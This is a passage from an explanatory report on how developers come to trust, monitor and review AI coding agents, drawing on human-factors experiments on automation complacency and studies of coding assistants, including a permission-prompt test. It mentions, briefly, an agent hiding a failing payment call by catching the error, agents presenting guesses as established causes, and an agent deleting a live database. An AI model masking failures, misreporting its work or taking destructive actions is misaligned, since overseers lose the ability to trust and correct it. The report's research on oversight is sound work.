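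A merge also doesn't prove that the code was right, since maintainers can merge a silent failure. Pinna and colleagues warn that merged requests may contain bugs. They also cite a study of projects that adopted Cursor, in which the speed gain faded after two months but code complexity and warnings from automatic checkers kept accumulating. Merged changes that cause such problems still count as successes in the merge rate.

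### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Hong's November 2026 test at Epoch AI avoids some of these problems. Epoch chose the tasks and graded the results by hand, so the outcome does not depend on which jobs users felt comfortable delegating or on whether a busy maintainer noticed a fault. None of the six recent models tested met the standard for employees.

The method also affects which tasks are included. People at work don't delegate jobs they expect an agent to do badly, but a tester looking for the limits of current models has reason to include them. The standard is also higher than in the other studies. A report that needs an hour of editing would fall short of what Epoch expects from an employee, but could still save the person who delegated it a day. The result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's researchers getting usable work from agents on many of their tasks.

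The higher success rates, from OpenAI and GitHub, are for jobs that people had already judged suitable for an agent, and people had often corrected the work in the pull requests. A developer who starts delegating everything, or stops correcting the agent's work, should expect a lower success rate than either.

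## How people's trust follows a machine's reliability

People decide which jobs to give an agent partly based on what they have seen it do. Their trust therefore affects how often the agent succeeds in real use, as well as how much of its work they check. Since the 1980s, human-factors researchers have studied how people come to trust machines, often using simulated machines whose faults they could control.

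### Faults in a simulated juice plant

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment in which people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant for two hours a day over three days. They controlled two pumps and a heater, and could switch each one between automatic and manual control. After each trial, they rated their trust on a ten-point scale. Over 60 trials, trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after trials 26 and 40, when the pump did not respond accurately, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021).

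Each fault reduced trust most right away, but still had some effect several trials later. Trust did not fully recover when the automation became more reliable. Lee and See suggest that this was partly because operators who had switched to manual control could not see how well the automatic control worked. The same could easily happen with a coding agent. If a developer stops delegating database changes after one goes wrong, she won't find out that a model released six months later does them well.

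Operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in running the plant by hand, and manual control when it did not. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias for or against automation in a statistical model. The model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers.

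Trust does not fully explain that result. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) point out in *A Framework of Automation Use* that Lee and Moray's participants rarely changed control modes within a session, even after failures. Some people preferred automatic control and others manual, so much of the variation may reflect lasting preferences rather than reactions to faults.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of using an AI tool for a programming task. Less experienced programmers were more confident in the tool than in themselves, while experienced programmers were more confident in themselves. If the juice plant findings apply to programmers, the people most inclined to rely on an agent are those least able to spot its mistakes. But experienced people can also be wrong to prefer their own work. Lee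 and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that performed exactly as well as they did.

### What each success and failure does to trust

Yang, Schemanske and Searle tested what happens when faults are more common than they were in the juice plant. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then saw 40 pairs, each containing one of those pictures. For each pair, they chose the picture they remembered, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and chose again. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. After learning whether their final choice was correct, participants rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

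| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

With participants' own choices held constant, a wrong recommendation lowered trust roughly three times as much as a right one raised it. Bad advice lowered trust less when participants had ignored it than when they had followed it, although it was equally strong evidence of a poor aid in both cases. Developers may likewise lose less trust in a language model when they catch its faulty patch before release.

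By the end, average trust was 57 in the group with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid. On average, therefore, people can learn roughly how reliable a machine is from 40 attempts. Trust varied widely between individuals, especially in the 70% group, where the standard deviation was 26 points.

Users of coding agents often lack the feedback that these participants got after every choice. If an agent's wrong patch looks finished and nobody tests it, the developer counts it as a success and trusts the agent more. An agent whose failures all look like successes will seem perfect until someone finds the faults, so she will probably trust it more and check it less than an agent that fails more often but obviously.

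A fault's predictability can affect trust as much as its size. According to Lee and See's review, a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large constant error, and people were willing to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. For example, a developer can work well with an agent that never updates the documentation, because she knows what to add. When automation starts out unreliable and later improves, people still trust it less than its improved performance warrants.

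### Mistakes that people see

Dzindolet and her colleagues studied trust by having students look for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs of terrain, each shown for three quarters of a second. In one set of experiments, the students gave their own answer before seeing an automated detector's. Afterwards, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly chosen trials, at $0.50 in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among students who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers.

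In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named a similar reaction "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human. In later studies, however, people accepted an imperfect algorithm more readily when they could adjust its forecasts, and those who had not seen an algorithm err often gave its advice more weight than a person's. Developers can edit an agent's patch, so they may be more tolerant of its mistakes than participants in the original experiments.

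Explaining why a machine might err can also keep people from losing trust in it. In three studies with the soldier task, *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003) found that students considered the detector trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless someone had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both their trust in the detector and their reliance on it.

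Explaining an error is useful if it helps people predict the next one. A developer who knows that an agent can't see the live server's settings can check the jobs that depend on them. But an explanation doesn't make the tool more accurate, and coding agents often present a guess about a cause as established. If an agent blames a failed job on an outdated library, the developer may trust it again without good reason.

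People do not always underuse an aid after seeing it err. When Dzindolet and colleagues showed the detector's answer first, students gave wrong answers on 27% of the slides that the detector got wrong, but on only 13% of those it got right. They were more likely to err by following the detector than by ignoring it, whether it was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. The two sets of experiments measured reliance differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, delegation is closer to the experiments that showed the answer first, because a developer usually sees the agent's patch before working out her own.

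### Whether an unreliable aid is worse than none

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments and estimated that automation improves performance if it is right more than about 70% of the time. Below that level, it may make performance worse. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) puts the threshold at around 75% and adds that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it.

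Both figures come from diagnostic aids, which report, for example, whether a machine has a fault. The figures don't transfer to coding agents, which do the work themselves. On a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, guessing is right half the time, so an aid that is right 60% of the time adds little and can distract a person who would have done better alone. An agent that writes a correct patch 40% of the time is far better than guessing, and could save time if its failures are obvious and have minor consequences. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time could still do more harm than good if the remaining 5% of its attempts destroy data.

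Lee and See concluded that no single level of reliability leads people to distrust a machine, because trust also depends on the timing and consequences of failures and on what the user expected. The 70% figure is therefore not a threshold for distrust. In some of the experiments they reviewed, trust fell quickly below a certain reliability, but that level ranged from 60% to 90%.

### Trust in one function or in the whole system

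A person's trust in a tool can match its average reliability but still be too high or too low for a particular task. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how well trust distinguishes between levels of capability. At OpenAI, agents were far more successful at monitoring jobs than at writing code for running models, so if a researcher trusted them almost equally with both, that trust would have poor resolution.

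Trust also needs to be specific to the function and the occasion. Lee and See call the second requirement temporal specificity, which means that trust changes when circumstances change what the tool can do. With a coding agent, the change in circumstances could be a model update or a request that has grown much longer.

In experiments, people sometimes made such distinctions. Muir and Moray (1996), who also simulated a process plant, found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. When a car's adaptive cruise control fails, drivers can lose trust only in the cruise control or also in the car's other automated systems. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust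 with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, call the first reaction component-specific trust and the second system-wide trust.

A coding agent does little to help users make these distinctions. They type a request to rename a variable into the same text box as a request to change how customers log in, and the agent's reports on the two jobs look much alike. If people treat an agent as one component, Muir and Moray's result suggests that distrust will spread from one type of job to another, and trust may spread the same way. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched them use a coding agent. The engineers applied similar levels of trust to routine template code and security-critical code. The sample is small, but these professionals could have described the difference in risk.

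### From one right answer to the next question

Nobody can test an agent on every possible job, so people have to generalize from the results they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 sets of test problems on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

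For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, but the changes they did make followed a pattern that software could learn. A small language model trained on the judgements predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. A wrong answer to an easy question made people doubt the model on harder ones, but a right answer had little effect. This makes sense for judging a person, since someone who fails at arithmetic is unlikely to manage calculus.

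Language models do not always fit that pattern. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, correctly calculated an economic quantity but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of which footballers had swapped positions in one puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

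Vafa and colleagues use a simple formula to show why such mistakes matter. If a user gives model *f* a range of questions *x*, the model's success rate in use is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

Here *t* is 1 if the model answers question *x* correctly and 0 otherwise, and *h* is the share of the user's questions that are *x*. An ordinary benchmark fixes these shares in advance. In real use, they depend on what the user believes the model can do, so a more capable model can have a lower success rate.

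In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who understands the first model gives it only arithmetic questions, and the model always answers correctly. After seeing the second model solve an advanced problem, the user gives it all three kinds of question. The second model can do more than the first, but if the three kinds are equally common, its success rate is only 67%.

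Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by scoring how well people's predicted expectations matched the answers of eight models. The score can weight wrong answers more heavily, to reflect a user who delegates only when very confident. The columns below show the confidence such a user would require, and higher scores are better.

| | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
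| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score for users who required 50% or 90% confidence and the worst for those who required 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. The evidence for a reversal is weak because the scores at 99% are nearly equal. Those scores mostly measure how much people would have doubted the wrong answers, and the figure is just under 40% for every model. A safer reading is that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than the smaller models, but its mistakes were no easier to predict.

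The study has other limits. The expectations in the table are the trained model's predictions rather than people's own judgements, and each is based on a single earlier answer, while someone who has used an agent for months has seen far more. All eight models are long out of date, and none was working as a coding agent. But OpenAI's figures show that agents are still more reliable at some types of work than others, and users still have to guess which jobs resemble the ones that went well.

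### A hard refactoring and an easy setting

Suppose the developer from the billing example asks an agent to split her service's largest billing file into smaller parts without changing what the code does. The job affects 40 files and would take her two days. She reads the diff closely, runs the tests and finds nothing wrong. Over the next month, the agent completes four similar jobs.

Her next request seems trivial. She wants the service to wait three days instead of one before retrying a failed card payment. The agent changes the number in a settings file, runs the tests and reports that the new delay is in place. She approves the one-line change at a glance. But on the live server, a delay set in the hosting company's control panel overrides the file, so the service keeps retrying after one day.

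Her reasoning would have been sound if the agent were equally skilled at every kind of job. Suppose she first thought the agent was equally likely to be good, succeeding at 95% of jobs of every kind, or mediocre, succeeding at 60%. She would then have given the settings change a 78% chance of success. A good agent is ten times as likely as a mediocre one to complete five refactorings successfully, so seeing five successes would raise her estimate for the settings change to 92%. If she checks only jobs she thinks have less than a 90% chance of success, she would now stop checking settings changes.

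The refactorings were poor evidence about the settings change. Everything the agent needed for them was in the repository, and the existing tests exposed its mistakes while it worked. For the settings change, the crucial fact was on a server the agent could not see, and the tests read the same file it had edited. If agents get only 60% of such changes right, her estimate is 32 percentage points too high, and more successful refactorings would push the estimate even higher.

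When a customer's bank complains about the retries, the developer may overreact and stop giving the agent refactorings too, although its ability to do them hasn't changed. She would do better to sort jobs by whether the agent can see everything that affects the result and whether a test would catch a mistake. By that standard, she needed to check the live server for the one-line change, which would have taken about a minute.

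## Automation complacency in laboratory experiments

The developer who approved the one-line settings change at a glance checked less than the job required, which is an example of automation complacency. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied this behaviour by having participants supervise machines that sometimes fail and counting how many failures the participants catch. In a laboratory, the researchers know about every failure, including those the participants miss.

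### Four gauges and two other jobs

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a personal computer in two experiments. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment in detail. In it, 24 adults did three jobs at once, in separate windows on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level, and supervised software that monitored four engine gauges.

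The pointers on the gauges normally wavered around the middle. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of them shifted away from the middle. If the software detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. If the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. After ten seconds, the simulation reset the gauge even if nobody had responded, so participants who missed a malfunction had no sign that they had missed it.

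The software's reliability differed between groups:

| Reliability | Malfunctions the software caught, per ten minutes | Malfunctions left to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable | 14 and 9, in alternate ten-minute blocks | 2 and 7, in alternate blocks |

The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, because the software would monitor the gauges. They also said the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. Each participant worked four half-hour sessions.

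In the first ten minutes, the constant and variable groups did not differ significantly. After that, the variable groups caught more failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth ten-minute block, while the rate in the constant groups stayed low. The averages usually quoted from the experiment are 82% with variable reliability and 33% with constant reliability. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off, so participants had to detect every malfunction themselves. The constant groups improved but still did worse than the variable groups.

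In the other experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor. Parasuraman and colleagues found that these participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. The failures were therefore easy to see, and people missed them only when they had other tasks.

The variable group's advantage did not come from seeing more failures. People in the constant, low-reliability group had seven failures to catch in every block, more than the variable group's average of 4.5, but they did no better than people who had only two per block. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the effect of constant reliability from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view of something that forms at the first encounter and strengthens each time the thing behaves the same way. People have no reason to revise their view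 of software that fails at a steady rate, even a high one.

The effect outweighed a difference in the software's reliability. At the average detection rates, someone using the constant, high-reliability software would miss about 1.3 failures in ten minutes. Someone using the variable software would face more than twice as many failures but miss about 0.8.

Neither version of the software was as reliable as most real automation, and the participants were not professional pilots. However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency also affects experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. A senior developer can therefore become complacent even if she has reviewed a lot of code.

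### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency as a matter of attention. People can't attend to everything, so they attend to what seems to need it, and a machine that usually works doesn't seem to. Ignoring the machine has bad consequences only when it fails, so the longer it runs without failing, the more reasonable ignoring it seems. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to "learned carelessness", in which people become careless because carelessness has had no bad consequences.

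They explain automation bias in a similar way. Someone with an automated adviser pays less attention to other evidence, and so may overlook a problem because the adviser did not report it (an omission error) or follow advice that other available evidence contradicts (a commission error).

Another experiment in the 1992 report illustrates how shifting attention away from an automated job can help people with their other work but leave errors unnoticed. Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three jobs for ten minutes at a time. People did better at the joystick task and at watching the gauges when the software handled one of their other jobs. But the software made occasional small deviations, which people were supposed to note and report afterwards. They reported 50% of those in the joystick task, 40% of those on the gauges and 25% of those in the fuel task. They may have noticed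 some of the others but forgotten them, because the researchers deliberately did not ask after every block.

Poor screen layout doesn't seem to cause this complacency. In 1997, Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman repeated the flight simulation with the gauges in the centre of the screen, and people still monitored poorly when the automation's reliability was constant. So showing a developer the diff in a coding tool doesn't guarantee that she will examine it.

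### Bainbridge's ironies

Ten years before the gauge experiment, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation leaves people the work they do worst. Designers automate whatever they can, and operators get what remains, including the job of watching the automation. Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a source of information on which very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

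The efficient monitoring in the gauge-only experiment does not refute this, because its participants had something to catch every few minutes, while Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants where failures are rare.

A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer processes more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. A developer is in a similar position when an agent writes code in an unfamiliar language and she can judge only whether it looks reasonable.

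People who supervise automated work also gradually lose the knowledge they need to supervise it. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine hasn't had that preparation and may also be out of practice. In the billing example, a developer who wrote the invoice code last month would recognize a fix in the wrong file. If agents have rewritten that code six times since she last worked on it, she may have to study it before she can judge the patch.

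Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. Similarly, if a call to a payment provider keeps failing, a coding agent might add code that catches the error and continues. The program then stops crashing even though some payments never go through.

### More automation and worse recovery

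Bainbridge presented an argument without measurements. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested part of that argument by combining the results of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems by degree of automation. The degree rises as a machine takes over more of the work, and as it moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out.

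With more automation, people and machines together did better at routine work, and people generally had a lower workload. But when the automation failed, people who had more of it coped worse. They also tended to know less about what was going on. These harms were most likely once automation moved from helping people analyse information to choosing actions.

A coding agent is well past that point because it both chooses and makes the changes. A tool that only listed possible locations of the billing fault would leave the choice to the developer. She would work more slowly but would probably understand the billing code better if the fix later went wrong. The experiments mostly involved control tasks that required a quick response to failures, so they may overstate the harm in programming, where a developer can often undo the change and take an afternoon to work out what happened.

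### Why people miss rare faults

People also miss rare targets when searching for them is their only task. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

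Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, gives the usual explanation for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They need more evidence before they report one, and they give up sooner on images where they have found nothing. Some misses may be simpler mistakes, because in some experiments people fall into a rhythm of answering "nothing there" and press the key too quickly.

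If code reviewers behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of an agent's faults as the agent improves, but the number they miss can still fall. At Wolfe's miss rates, a reviewer of 1,000 patches would miss 35 faults if half the patches were faulty and three if 1% were. Someone who assumed that reviewers always catch 93% of faults would expect them to miss fewer than one with 1% faulty.

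These percentages come from pictures in which anyone who looks in the right place can see the target. Faults in code can be much harder to recognize, so code reviewers may miss more than 7% of them even when faults are common.

### Whether a second person helps

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues found that adding a second person did not help people catch an automated aid's mistakes in a simulated flight task. Two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to overlook problems that the aid did not report (omission errors) and to follow the aid when other instruments contradicted it (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

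Visual search gives a similar result. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, including having two people search together, which did not help.

In both cases, the second person had the same information as the first. If the aid failed to mention a fault, neither crew member had a prompt to look for it. Two developers who read the same diff and the same confident summary are in a similar position. The second would probably add more by checking something different, such as switching a test customer's plan and looking at the charge, ideally before reading the agent's explanation. The crew experiment did not test this kind of second check, so it does not show that second checks are useless.

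### When missed failures are not complacency

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed failures do not prove complacency. Looking at one instrument means not looking at another, so someone who divides attention perfectly will still miss some failures. It may be right to check a system only occasionally if it seldom fails.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a participant in the gauge experiment glances at the gauges at random moments, *r* times per second on average, and spots any fault on display. A fault that lasts *D* seconds goes unseen with probability e^(−*rD*). If each glance costs *c*, each missed failure costs *L*, and failures occur at a rate of λ per second, the average cost per second is

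$$C(r) = cr + \lambda L e^{-rD}$$

The cost is lowest when the share of failures missed is

$$e^{-rD} = \frac{c}{\lambda L D}$$

If the right side is 1 or more, it isn't worth looking at all. Otherwise, halving the failure rate doubles the share of failures that the best policy misses, so the number missed per hour stays the same. A sensible supervisor can therefore be expected to detect a smaller share of failures as the machine improves.

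In this model, a participant who glances every 25 seconds catches 33% of ten-second failures, and one who glances about every six seconds catches 82%. With two failures in ten minutes, a participant would need about 80 extra glances to catch one more. That could easily be a poor use of attention for someone told to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

Two results from the experiment suggest that sensible economizing does not fully explain the missed failures. The people who caught 82% of failures did no worse at the joystick and fuel tasks, so the extra attention apparently took little away from those tasks. Also, people with seven failures per block should have looked more often than people with two. Under the model, if missing 67% of failures was right with two per block, missing 19% would have been right with seven, but the two constant groups did not differ significantly. Neither result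 is conclusive, because only 24 people were divided among the conditions.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* uses a more detailed analysis and reaches a different result. It calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this kind and concludes that this does not depend on how reliable the automation is. In earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others but became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The disagreement between this model and the simpler one shows how much a finding of complacency depends on what the researcher assumes about the harm from monitoring too much or too little.

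Better evidence would compare what people look at with what they need to look at. In 2008, J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey did this with 24 people running a simulated process-control system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could call up the readings needed to verify each diagnosis before acting on it. Many checked too few readings, and those who checked least were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. This avoids much of Moray and Inagaki's objection, because the researchers measured incomplete checking directly instead of inferring it from missed failures.

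A researcher applying the same standard to a developer would need to know the agent's failure rate, the stakes, and how long a useful check takes. People can also check too much. Bainbridge cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

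Warning people that a machine can fail does not ensure that they notice when it does. Participants in the gauge experiment were warned, but those whose automation had constant reliability still missed most of the failures. Bahner and her colleagues only told some participants during training that the diagnostic aid could be wrong, while they let others see it make mistakes. Those who had seen mistakes later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, although still not completely.

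A software team could do something similar by giving new members a few practice patches with known faults, each with a confident report from an agent. Bainbridge foresaw that artificially raising a machine's failure rate during real work might keep operators alert but would also teach them not to trust the machine. Using faulty patches only in training avoids this problem.

Another remedy is to return the job to the person periodically. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy had people work on the flight simulation for three half-hour sessions. For the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at catching the software's failures. Some participants then watched the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the software took over again. Afterwards, they caught significantly more of its failures than people whose gauges had stayed automated. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive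 recovery under automation* later reproduced both this benefit and the effect of variable reliability in a computer model of human performance.

Bainbridge had suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, mainly to preserve skill. A developer could similarly fix an occasional billing bug by hand to keep up her knowledge of the billing code, which should help her judge the next patch. But fixing a bug by hand could take half a day, compared with ten minutes of watching gauges. The experiment followed people for less than an hour afterwards, so it doesn't establish how often she would need to do this.

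Attempts to help people find rare targets have had mixed results. In the series that included paired searchers, the only method that worked was giving people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on their answers. It also led them to report more targets that were not there, and in code review each false alarm would send someone looking for a bug that does not exist. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images with known cancers did not improve detection over having each image screened twice.

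Changing the instructions worked better in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, which asked people to pick the item most like a target in every display instead of saying whether a target was present. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, this greatly reduced the tendency to miss rare targets, without any training. A code reviewer could similarly ask which line of a diff is most likely to be wrong, instead of whether any line is wrong. This would force a search even when the patch looks fine, but the experiments used simple displays and the results may not carry over to code.

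### From gauges to patches

In the gauge experiments, people whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently. A pilot in flight often cannot set other tasks aside, because a gauge has to be watched at the right moment. A developer can finish her email and then give the diff her full attention, since a patch stays the same until someone changes it. Setting aside time for review is therefore a sensible precaution.

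People can miss rare faults even when they have unlimited time to look. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, classic studies of vigilance used brief signals, whereas screening images stay on display until the viewer moves on. People miss rare targets in both. A code reviewer also decides when to stop looking, and is likely to stop sooner if the last hundred patches seemed fine, even if some had unnoticed faults.

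Faults in code are also harder to recognize than an off-centre pointer on a gauge. Someone can read every line of the mistaken invoice fix and still not realize that it leaves the double charge in place. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that 36 people supervising a coding agent readily caught faults that made a check fail visibly, but often missed faults that passed the checks, while remaining confident in their judgement. Some ran only generic checks and some misread evidence of the fault, so paying more attention would not necessarily have helped them.

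The developer can have software do some of the monitoring, as Bainbridge recommended for rare events in industrial plants. A test that switches a customer's plan and adds up the charges works just as well after a hundred successes. But Bainbridge also asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. A test based on the agent's misreading of the bug is like a broken alarm, and each time it passes, the developer has less reason to look.

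The experiments apply most directly to monitoring an agent while it runs. When an agent issues a command that deletes a live database, as in the Replit case, the developer has one chance to intervene, and she is often working on something else. She is then much like the participants who monitored gauges, which is another reason not to give the agent access to live data.

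## Experiments with people who use coding assistants

Anthropic tested how often people refuse when Claude Code asks for permission to run a plainly dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

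Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The fall in refusals from 17% to 5% is what research on complacency would predict, but it explains only a small part of why most testers approved the dangerous command. If the early rate had held, 17% of testers would have refused overall instead of 13.6%. Most people approved the command even near the start of a session, perhaps because they were already used to clicking through such prompts. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the beginning, and Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the command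 appeared.

The testers had the command in front of them and had to respond to it, yet they did worse than the participants in the 1993 gauge experiment, who caught about a third of failures under constant reliability. One likely reason is that the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Some may have read the command and approved it because they thought it could do no harm in a test environment. Under the simple model of sensible checking, someone who loses nothing from a missed failure should not check at all. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful, but that is a weaker motive than the risk of losing their own database. Developers would probably refuse more often on their own live servers, though nobody has run that experiment.

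Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, because it published the result to justify replacing the prompts with its automated check. That doesn't make the count wrong, and the vendor recorded it. But Anthropic compared its check only with a stream of mostly routine prompts. It did not test whether people refuse more often when an agent asks only about risky commands, which would make each prompt a warning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that frequent prompts are a poor safeguard, but much weaker evidence that people can't recognize a dangerous command. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

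### Accepting code from an assistant

Older experiments looked at whether people accept faulty code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on OpenAI's original Codex model, and 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of people who wrote a secure solution to each of four tasks.

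| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a piece of text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify its source | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder and no other | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

Results were mixed on the fifth task, formatting a number in C. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and accounted for people's experience, the assistant's effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). The effect was about as large as that of never having taken a security class.

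People with the assistant also rated their solutions as more secure, on average, for every task. Among them, those who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure code. On the file task, their average trust ratings were 4.0 and 1.5, respectively. This is the opposite of calibrated trust, but the cause is unclear. Trusting the assistant may have led people to skip checks, or people who knew about security may have both distrusted it and written better code.

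Some participants tested whether their code worked but not whether it was secure. One received a working but insecure solution to the signing task, wrote tests for it, and submitted it when the tests passed. Such tests usually miss security faults, so they may have made this participant more confident without making the code safer.

The size of the effect is now mainly of historical interest because the model is several generations old. Other results from the time were milder. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C with an assistant produced 10% more security bugs than people without one. It also cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 37% to 27%.

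*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a study at Saarland University in Germany, compared a coding assistant with a human partner. Nineteen computer science students spent 45 minutes adding functions to a small password manager. Twelve worked in pairs without AI, and seven worked alone with GitHub Copilot while thinking aloud. The researchers divided the recordings into episodes in which someone tried to fill a gap in their knowledge, then classified how each episode ended.

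An episode ended in "trust" when a person accepted a contribution without fully understanding it. This happened more than twice as often with Copilot as with a human partner. The human pairs had about twice as many episodes per session (35 compared with 18), but one in eight of theirs ended because the pair got sidetracked, which almost never happened with Copilot. People also learned from Copilot's suggestions. Most had forgotten that changes to the database need a command to save them, and when Copilot suggested that command in one function, they realized that the other functions needed it too.

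In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, who led the research, attributes students' uncritical acceptance of Copilot's suggestions to "a certain degree of complacency". The experiment can't establish that complacency was the cause, because the researchers did not measure how often the accepted suggestions were wrong. If Copilot's suggestions were better than a fellow student's, examining them less would be sensible. The version of Copilot in the study also could not hold a conversation, so students could not ask it about a doubtful suggestion as they could ask a partner.

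The Saarland result is not evidence that a second reviewer would help with an agent's patch, because the students in each pair were questioning each other's ideas. Two reviewers would both be looking at work that neither had produced, like the flight crews who did no better than individuals.

### Learning with an assistant and finding errors later

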